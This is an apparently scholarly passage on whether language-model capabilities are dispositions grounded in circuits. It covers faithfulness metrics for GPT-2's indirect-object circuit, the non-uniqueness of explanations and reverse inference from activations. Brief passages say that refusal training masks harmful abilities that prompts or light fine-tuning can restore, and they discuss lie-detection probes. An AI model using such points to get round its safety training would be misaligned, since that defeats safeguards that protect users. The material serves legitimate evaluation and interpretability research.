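Developers also train models on more than next-word prediction. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason through problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than its predecessors on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on coded messages still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. They conclude that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimization a system has gone through.

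Models with the same main objective can also differ in what they compute. In the original tests, Claude 3 decoded some of the rare cipher shifts that GPT-4 failed to decode, which suggested to McCoy and colleagues that it had a more general strategy. Both models were trained mostly on next-word prediction, so knowing that objective would not have let anyone predict which of them could decode a shift of 12.

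## Capabilities as dispositions and the structures that ground them

The claim that a model can decode a shift of 12 is about what it would do with such a message, whether or not anyone ever gives it one. Philosophers call this kind of property a *disposition*, and their usual example is fragility. A wine glass that never breaks can still be fragile, because it would have broken if someone had dropped it. A ball's roundness is instead a *categorical* property, because it depends only on the shape the ball has now. The structure that makes the glass fragile, roughly the way its molecules hold together, is the *categorical base* of its fragility.

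If a capability is a disposition, a circuit may be its base, the structure that grounds it. Whether finding the circuit also means finding the capability depends on how a disposition relates to its base.

### Defining fragility

The simplest definition uses a conditional:

an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle endorsed this analysis in 1949. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes several kinds of counterexample. In one, a fragile glass sits in packing material. It would not break if struck, but it still seems fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* its fragility. In another, due to David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck,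 but it isn't fragile and only *mimics* fragility.

Lewis proposed that an object has a disposition if it has some internal property that, together with the circumstances, would cause the behavior. This definition handles some counterexamples but not the packed glass, which doesn't break when struck even though its internal structure is intact. Others, including Sungho Choi, defend the simple definition. In their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing.

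Similarly, a language model that has memorized the answers to a test mimics a capability, and a filter that blocks a model's answers may mask one.

### Ryle, Armstrong and the three theses

Ryle denied that dispositions are causes. In his example, which Kistler discusses, a polite man passes the salt at dinner. The man has been polite for years, so his politeness can't explain why he passed the salt at that moment. The cause was an event, such as hearing his neighbor ask for it. On this view, when we call someone polite, we predict what they would do in various circumstances and don't posit a hidden cause. Petersson (1999) objects that someone who calls a thing fragile also claims to know something about its inner nature. Kistler adds that unchanging properties can be causes, since a steady voltage and a wire's resistance together determine the current.

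David Armstrong identified a disposition with the structure that grounds it, much as physicists identified a gas's temperature with the average energy of its molecules. On his view, a glass's fragility is its molecular structure. That structure helps cause the glass to break, so the fragility does too.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, defended a position between these two:

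- **Causal thesis.** Every disposition has a causal base.
- **Distinctness thesis.** The disposition is not the same thing as its base.
- **Impotence thesis.** The disposition itself causes nothing.

The usual argument for distinguishing dispositions from the structures that ground them is that different structures can produce the same disposition. A glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, so fragility can't be identical to the structure of either. Fragility then seems causally impotent, because the blow and the structure of the glass already account for the breaking. Kistler accepts that dispositions are distinct from their structures but denies that they are impotent.

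### Succeeding when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted the conditional analysis to language models. On their account, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. The model doesn't have to succeed under all conditions, just as someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail in a dark room.

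The reference to trying excludes accidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This definition does not assume that models have intentions. In their proposed behavioral test, the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but writing "plus" for "+" should not. The model that always answers 57 fails because its answer doesn't change when the numbers do.

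An evaluator would score only the outputs that were attempts. For example, suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 sums and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin caution that the evidence is weaker when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

They also acknowledge limits to the behavioral test. It can't distinguish two capabilities that would always produce the same outputs, and for some capabilities, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant.

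Consistent mistakes raise the same difficulty as the cash register that runs out of digits. A model whose totals are always one too high passes the test for trying to add, because its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording. But describing it as giving the number after the total predicts its answers better, and under that description it always succeeds.

An evaluator who calls the answers failed attempts at addition needs to appeal to the model's purpose or to evidence from inside it. For example, researchers might find that the model computes the correct total and that a later component then adds one. Harding and Sharadin accept that deciding what a model is trying to do may require intervening on its internal representations, so interpretability has a role even in their account, which begins with behavior.

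### Measuring without a mechanism

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also treat capabilities as dispositions, and they require every disposition to have a causal basis. They distinguish capabilities, which vary with the demands of a task, from propensities, which vary with incentives. They write both as

p(v | π, θ)

This is the probability of a behavior v, given the relevant features of the situation, π, and the hidden properties of the system, θ.

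In their arithmetic example, v is giving the correct answer, and π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Researchers keep the model fixed, vary these features and record how often it is right. Here are invented results for two models:

| Type of sum | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short numbers, no carrying | 95% | 95% |
| Short numbers, carrying | 95% | 45% |
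| Long numbers, no carrying | 45% | 95% |
| Long numbers, carrying | 45% | 45% |

Each row is a value of π, and the models differ in θ. A benchmark with equal numbers of each type would give both models 70%, even though one fails on long problems and the other on problems that require carrying. Voudouris and colleagues identify the capability with the whole pattern, not the average. They compare a benchmark average to dipping eight makeshift temperature indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, into a cup of tea and reporting a temperature of 62.5% because five of them reacted.

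The base has to exist, but this procedure does not require finding it or knowing what θ consists of. An engineer can measure how much force breaks a glass without knowing anything about molecules. Voudouris and colleagues therefore hold that measuring dispositions is logically independent of mechanistic interpretability.

This is right for the range that researchers have tested, but less secure beyond it. Voudouris and colleagues also want to estimate abilities that are too dangerous to test, by measuring safe tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating. They compare this to estimating the strength of a material without breaking it. But the device with the table of stored sums would score perfectly up to 56, and those scores would give no sign that it fails at 57. Extrapolation assumes that the same cause keeps operating, and looking inside is one way to check whether it does.

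### What finding the base shows

Suppose researchers find the attention heads that let a model give antonyms after a few examples. The three views of dispositions differ on what the researchers have found.

On Armstrong's view, researchers who find the circuit that produces a model's antonyms have found the capability itself. The circuit can be observed like any other part of the network, and it causes the answers. But another model may produce antonyms with different parts. Paterson (2021) notes in *Dispositions and Token Identity* that anyone who identifies dispositions with their bases has to account for such cases. A defender could identify each model's capability with that model's own circuit. Then saying that both models can give antonyms would mean only that they behave similarly, not that they share an internal property.

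On the distinctness view, the researchers have found only the base. The capability is the property of having some structure or other that would produce the right answers, so models with different circuits can share it. If the impotence thesis is also true, the capability never causes a score. By Borsboom and colleagues' causal standard, a benchmark might then validly measure a base but not a capability. The reply Freiesleben considers, that finding a circuit shows a capability to be a real cause, therefore works only if Armstrong's view or Kistler's is correct.

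On Ryle's view, the circuit explains why the model can give antonyms, but it isn't part of what the statement "the model can give antonyms" means. This makes the capability an intervening variable. The view is coherent, but it makes it hard to explain why a mimic lacks the disposition it appears to have. The styrofoam dish satisfies the conditional for fragility because it would break if struck, and the natural reason to deny that it is fragile is that the wrong process would break it.

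The distinctness view seems to fit language models best, because researchers have found different mechanisms behind similar behavior. The impotence thesis is more doubtful, since Kistler's position distinguishes capabilities from the structures that ground them without denying that capabilities have effects.

Even on Armstrong's view, researchers who have found the base still need claims about what the model would do. Nobody can tell from a single run whether a group of heads is the base for giving antonyms or only for handling those particular words, so researchers have to establish what the heads would do with other prompts. They can do this far more thoroughly with a model than with a glass, which breaks only once, but they are still testing a disposition.

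### Some base or one common base

Finding that a capability has *some* internal basis is nearly trivial for a working model. In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman defends the claim that any physical object with a disposition has an internal characteristic that gives it that disposition. One objection he discusses is that two objects might be alike inside and still have different dispositions. Whether or not that objection succeeds for objects in general, a language model computes its probabilities from its weights and the text it receives, so its weights and architecture are part of the cause of anything it reliably does. Likewise, a device's internal structure is part of the cause of the sums it gives, whether it looks them up in a stored table or adds.

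The informative claim is that one structure underlies many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes everyday terms such as "fragile" from dispositions stated in full, such as the disposition to break when struck. "Fragile" may also cover cracking when twisted or, for a house of cards, collapsing. Similarly, "can learn in context" is an everyday term, while "gives the antonym after five example pairs" is much closer to a full statement. Each fully stated disposition that a model has must have a base of some kind. Davies's standard for a competence requires that they all share one base, which could easily be false.

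A common base also gives researchers a reason to generalize from some tasks to others. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. A dog that always sits for its owner and ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit on command, but not a robust one. By the reasoning of Kim's jade example, a model's success on antonyms and capitals is better evidence that it will succeed on plurals if the same heads handle all three.

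Even if the tasks had no underlying mechanism in common, that wouldn't show that the model can't do them. Different structures can produce the same disposition. For example, a glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded, and a house of cards is fragile because of how the cards are stacked.

### Masked capabilities

A disposition can be masked, meaning that its base remains but something else prevents the behavior. Opium still has the power to make people sleepy, even though someone who also takes a strong enough stimulant may stay awake. Harding and Sharadin describe a model with a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps the harmful ability, but the system that users interact with lacks it. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box, and ask evaluators to say whether they are measuring the glass alone or the glass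 and box together. The glass may still break if someone shakes the box hard enough, so safety evaluators may need to measure both the model and the full system.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences among outputs to adjust the weights. This changes the model itself, so there is no box to remove. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training usually makes a model try to fulfill such requests less often but leaves its ability to do so intact. The training changes the weights relatively little, further training easily undoes it, and some prompts get around it.

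Without some restriction, people could credit any model with a masked capability. Kistler describes a similar danger in chemistry. The phlogiston theory predicted that burning things lose weight, but they gain it. A defender could say that burning things have a hidden power to lose weight, which never shows because phlogiston has negative weight. Kistler thinks that scientists may posit a hidden power only if they can explain independently why it stays hidden, as air resistance explains why a feather falls slowly. By this standard, someone who says that a model has a masked capability needs evidence of what masks it, such as a component whose removal restores the behavior.

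Researchers also need to have linked the structure to the behavior somewhere, perhaps in a copy of the model from before the refusal training. Otherwise they could not tell which capability the structure underlies. The same problem affects attempts to read unexpressed knowledge from a model's activations.

Harding and Sharadin raise a harder case, in which refusal training works so well that no prompt gets the model to try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet they think people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest the analysis could require that an action leading to success be "practically available" to the model, meaning that the model has some real probability of taking it.

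Evidence about the structure that grounds the ability suggests a different answer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may have left intact the structure that produced harmful text and added something that suppresses it, in which case the ability is masked. Or it may have destroyed the structure, in which case the ability is gone. Both models would refuse every request, but someone with access to the weights could probably restore a suppressed ability with a little further training, whereas they would have to teach a destroyed one again.

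## How much of the behavior a mechanism must explain

To tell a suppressed ability from a destroyed one, researchers have to know which parts of a model produce the behavior, and they rarely find all of them. They usually report that the parts they did find, called a circuit, reproduce some percentage of the full model's performance. Whether that is enough to show that a capability is real depends partly on what the percentage measures. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

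### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They made their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each prompt they measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, so on a typical prompt the model gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

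A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that carry out roughly this procedure.

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads send a similar signal, with the help of previous-token heads.
2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". They pass on which name to avoid and where it first occurred, and the position matters more than the name.
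3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they find to the output. The signal from step 2 steers them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

The induction heads in this circuit help mark a position instead of predicting the next token, which is unusual. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. Eight backup heads copy the name when the usual name movers are missing, an example of self-repair.

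Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backward from the output with a method they call *path patching*. They replaced one head's output to a particular later component with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Unlike ordinary ablation, which shows only that a head matters, path patching also shows which later heads depend on it.

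### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of everything outside it with an average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. The average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name. They judged the circuit by three criteria.

*Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. One common way to express it is

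faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference) × 100%

In a made-up example, the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 14 and "John" a logit of 10, while the circuit gives them 12 and 9. The logit differences are 4 and 3, so the circuit's faithfulness on this prompt is 75%. The real circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so its faithfulness was 87%.

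*Completeness* requires that the circuit and the full model respond alike when researchers remove the same heads from both. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. An explanation that mentioned only one would be perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the model could still do the task with that circuit removed. Wang and colleagues' circuit did well when they removed random groups of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the groups whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found some that produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original effect.

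*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to contribute. Every head passed, because Wang and colleagues found a setting for each in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Judging a circuit by faithfulness alone can favor the worse explanation. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower a name's score. The smaller circuit came closer to the full model, within 0.1, but it diverged from the model much more than the larger circuit did when they removed random groups of heads.

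### Effect recovered and cases covered

The 87% is the average share of the effect that the circuit recovers on one kind of prompt. It is not the share of GPT-2 small's ability to identify indirect objects that the circuit explains, because it doesn't measure how many of the ability's cases the circuit covers. A circuit could recover 99% of the effect on every prompt from a single template while covering almost none of the ways people mention a recipient.

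All the original templates mention one person twice and the other once. Since the circuit relies on this repetition, Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 small to make more errors if both names were repeated, as in "John and Mary reached the shop. Mary was in a good mood. John gave a drink to". The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

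Although this prediction from the mechanism was successful, the model still preferred the right name in over three quarters of the prompts that repeated both. The simple rule can't explain that, because it would drop both names. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover these prompts. It also doesn't cover sentences with no repeated name, such as "Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", where the model has to work out the recipient in some other way.

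The logit difference also compares only two words. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, but according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model completes only 79.7% of such prompts correctly. Much of the gap probably comes from prompts on which the model ranks some other word first, such as "the". A circuit could therefore recover the whole logit difference without explaining why the model outputs a name rather than another kind of word.

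Even rewording the task can change the mechanism, as the 2026 study of data-driven circuit discovery found for indirect object identification.

### How the method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways and got very different scores. One choice is the order in which to take averages. Here are invented results for three prompts, the first of which is the example above:

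| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |

Averaging the three percentages gives 150%, while averaging the logit differences first and then dividing gives 88%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages instead gives substantially higher scores on the real prompts. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

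Another choice is whether to ablate whole heads or the connections between them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same method.

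The choice of ablation method determines which task the circuit has to perform, so agreeing on a standard method would not be enough, as it could be if the method only added noise. Replacing an attention head's output with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include whatever supplies that information. Replacing the output with an average over similar prompts leaves the information in place, so the circuit only has to choose which name.

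Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the method used to test it, even when the model's computation is known. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights a program had generated from known instructions. The model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries information about each token's position, which the model needs but which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the model, while substituting its value from another input changes nothing, so only the first method counts the connection as part of the circuit.

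Researchers can settle how much of a behavior a mechanism must explain only by saying what they want to explain. For example, someone who credits GPT-2 small with identifying indirect objects has to decide whether that ability includes predicting that the next word will refer to a person.

### Testing circuits against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

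- **Equivalence:** on any given prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other.
- **Independence:** once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains has no relation to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no connection that matters as little as one added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits that a program had built into small transformers and to four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of the found circuits completes the description of a Python function. Another picks a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

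| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python descriptions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit falling 1% short on every prompt would fail it. The other failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about 50% in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the indirect object circuit contributed, so a circuit can pass when its heads are tested but fail when its connections are.

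The indirect object circuit was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. That is good evidence that Wang and colleagues found something real, even though the circuit fails all three strict tests. The induction and Python circuits did better, but they are small and come from toy transformers, so their results may not carry over to larger models.

### Several explanations for the same behavior

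More than one circuit could pass all of these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

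Such explanations can conflict. For example, two algorithms can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, through different intermediate steps. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answers yes if the first check passes and the second fails. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answers yes if either check passes.

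Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same weights. Méloux and colleagues caution that their networks are very unlike language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

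Researchers can start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, an approach called *causal abstraction*. They learn a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, then copy some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the algorithm describes the network, the output should change as it would in the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. The proof relies on five assumptions, including that each layer preserves all the information about the input. In experiments, they perfectly matched an algorithm for identifying indirect objects to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. An untrained network still carries its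 input forward in scrambled form, and a flexible enough map can learn which changes to the scrambled values will produce the desired output.

With linear maps that can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the match became nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, and improved roughly as the model learned the task. These simpler maps are therefore more informative. But networks may store some information in nonlinear ways, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Their proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

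This problem doesn't directly affect the circuit in GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues intervened on particular heads rather than training a map. But other circuits might pass the same tests, and how much that matters depends on the claim. All 45,000 explanations of the small network have it computing XOR, so their differences matter only for claims about how it does so.

### The coverage of circuit tracing

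Wang and colleagues devoted a whole paper to one sentence pattern. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic have since developed a method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), that diagrams the computation behind any single output. They train a *replacement model*, in which units called features stand in for the original model's neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a recognizable concept. The diagram shows which features influenced each other and the output.

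For Anthropic's 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence, so the 50% figure applies to moderately hard prompts. To study one prompt, they add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the two models work the same way. They then prune the diagram, which typically removes nine tenths of its nodes and lowers the share of behavior it explains by 20%.

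The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reports satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. That figure is a share of prompts, while the 20% pruning figure measures the effect on a single prompt. Quoting only the pruning figure would make the method sound far more complete than its developers claim. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) likewise says that the diagrams only partially reveal a model's steps.

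The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. It can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the word the information came from. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, so a diagram of this kind would show "Mary" reaching the output but leave out the step that ruled out "John".

### How much detail an explanation needs

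Wang and colleagues' three-step rule leaves out a lot, including the backup heads and the heads that work against the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether such omissions are faults.

By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the parts of an explanatory model must match the parts of the mechanism, so the rule explains GPT-2 small's behavior to the extent that its steps match what the heads do. The steps match the name movers and the S-inhibition heads well. But no step corresponds to the eight backup heads, so the rule gives no basis for predicting that removing the name movers will do little harm.

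The philosophers Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that a researcher can often explain how a mechanism behaves by describing only how its parts are connected. Their main example is network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in the gene networks of different cells. One motif can respond to a sustained signal but not a brief one, whichever genes make it up, so describing the individual genes would hide what the cells have in common.

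On this view, "mark the repeated name, suppress it, copy what remains" could be the better explanation, because it might hold for many models with different heads. That would need to be tested. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, and found that some of the heads that directly affect the answer don't attend to either name.

Craver and Kaplan have since denied that they want every detail. They say a complete explanation includes the factors that make a difference to the behavior it concerns. This brings the two sides closer together, but it means that we must specify the behavior before we can judge whether an explanation of it is complete. For example, the backup heads barely affect the answer on an ordinary prompt but greatly affect what happens after an ablation.

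### The threshold for vindication

No fixed percentage of faithfulness is enough for a circuit to show that a capability is real, because the score depends on the ablation method and the same average can describe very different circuits. A circuit that recovers 87% of the effect on every prompt may be missing only some minor contributors. If a circuit instead recovers all of the effect on 87 of 100 prompts and none on the other 13, another mechanism probably produces the behavior on those 13, which is a reason to treat the capability as more than one.

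The spread of scores across cases is more useful than the average, and which cases to include depends on the capability being claimed. Researchers should choose the cases before they look for the circuit, or they may define the capability as whatever the circuit does. If the claimed capability is choosing whichever of two names is not repeated, Wang and colleagues' templates are a fair sample. If it is identifying indirect objects, the sample also needs sentences with pronouns, with both names repeated, and with neither repeated. If it is in-context learning, even a perfect account of how a model produces antonyms from a few examples would cover a tiny part of the range.

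A claim about a broad capability doesn't necessarily require a circuit to score higher on each prompt. A circuit that recovered 60% of the effect on every kind of task would be better evidence for one capability shared across tasks than a circuit that recovered 99% on a single template. The remaining 40% would still matter if it came from mechanisms that differed from task to task, because those mechanisms might determine whether the model succeeds on a new task.

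How much a mechanism must explain also depends on whether the claimed capability includes a particular method. Finding several equally good circuits need not undermine the claim that GPT-2 small picks out the unrepeated name, provided the circuits all imply the same behavior. But to show that the model does this by marking and suppressing the repeated name, researchers also need evidence against rival algorithms.

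The most defensible requirement is that whatever the circuit leaves unexplained be too small or too scattered to contain a second mechanism that would change the conclusion about whether the capability is real. Wang and colleagues tested this directly by searching for the worst cases, and their circuit did not pass. Its heads help cause GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, but when some of those heads are missing, parts of the model outside the circuit can produce much of the same preference.

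## Inferring cognitive processes from internal activity

Wang and colleagues started from a behavior, choosing the name that isn't repeated, and looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that produce it. Researchers often reason in the opposite direction, concluding from a system's internal activity that the system is reasoning, lying or holding something in mind. Neuroscientists call this *reverse inference*, and they worked out when it is weak before anyone applied it to language models.

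### Broca's area and language

Brain-imaging experiments usually show which brain regions become active when people do a certain thing. Reverse inference uses the active region to infer the mental process. In one study, people in a scanner could punish others who had cheated them in an economic game. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, and the researchers concluded that punishing is rewarding, because earlier studies had linked the striatum to reward.

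The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that this argument is not deductively valid. It would be valid if nothing except reward activated the striatum. Otherwise the activity is evidence of reward, and Bayes' theorem gives its strength:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) · P(process) ÷ [P(activity | process) · P(process) + P(activity | no process) · P(no process)]

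The *prior*, P(process), is the probability that the task engages the process, judged before anyone looks at the brain. The result depends heavily on P(activity | no process), or how often the region is active when the process is not engaged.

Poldrack tested the common inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to the use of language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity within a 20-millimeter cube in that area:

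| Type of comparison | Cube active | Cube not active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 19.1% |
| Other | 199 | 2,154 | 8.5% |

Suppose that a researcher thinks it equally likely that a task does or doesn't involve language. Activity in the cube raises the probability from 0.5 to

0.191 × 0.5 ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The ratio of 19.1 to 8.5, about 2.3, is the *Bayes factor*, which is how much the activity multiplies the odds that the process is engaged. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and a factor above 10 is strong. People mostly use reverse inference when a task was not designed to involve the process, so the prior should be low. With a prior of 0.1, the activity raises the probability only to 0.2.

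A smaller region gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a 4-millimeter cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimeter one. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimeter cube, so the name makes the location sound more precise than it is.

### Narrower comparisons and larger databases

Poldrack's calculation compares language with everything else in the database. Florian Hutzler replied in 2014 that researchers usually know which task the participants were doing, and should compare only experiments with similar tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region is active in 60% of reading experiments that require people to sound out words and in 5% of those that don't. The Bayes factor is then 12, even if dozens of unrelated tasks also activate the region. However, the conclusion holds only for reading.

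The philosopher Edouard Machery, also in 2014, defended reverse inference as a comparison between two hypotheses. On his account, brain activity favors one process over another if the activity is more probable given the first, and the researcher doesn't need to assign prior probabilities to them. A region that responds to many processes can therefore still help decide between two of them. But the comparison can't show that either hypothesis is true, since the task may involve a third process that nobody considered. Henson (2006) recommended a related strategy of designing experiments so that competing theories predict qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain.

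Other researchers tried to measure selectivity directly. Poldrack noted in 2011 that the base rates his formula requires had long been hard to obtain. Large databases of published results helped to supply them. Researchers could also train classifiers to recognize a mental process from a brain image, then test them on images not used in training. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) call this *decoding*. It replaces an informal guess with a measured error rate, but a classifier can only choose among the labels it was given. The 2006 database sorted cognition into broad categories such as attention, language and reasoning. If those categories divide the mind badly, an accurate classifier will reproduce the mistake. The labels therefore need revising too, as part of the cycle of task, capacity and mechanism that Francken and colleagues describe.

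### Reading variables out of models

A probe decodes variables from a language model's activations. Its success shows that the activations contain a variable, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

Trained networks also encode information they may not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task doesn't need them. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much the probed information matters to the model's behavior.

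A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is its strength on the current text. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero. A researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and names it, for example, "deception". Naming a feature this way is another reverse inference, because the feature may also be strong on crime novels or on any text that mentions trust.

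A feature's name can look convincing even when the model has not learned the concept it names. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders gave similarly interpretable features for transformers with random weights and for trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so its features probably reflect regularities in the text it processes. Hu and colleagues also note that separately trained autoencoders can find different features in the same activations, although the sets of features tend to span the same space.

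Attempts to build lie detectors show how a probe can learn the wrong variable. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, using affirmative statements. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later proposed that models represent truth along two directions, one that works for all statements and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Invented numbers show how a probe that adds the two together would go wrong:

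| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +2 | +1 |

If a positive total means "true", the probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Its training data would not have revealed this. A probe for the general direction alone would classify both kinds correctly, but it might still be detecting whether experts widely believe a statement, since that label agrees with "true" on nearly every statement in such a dataset.

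### From presence to role

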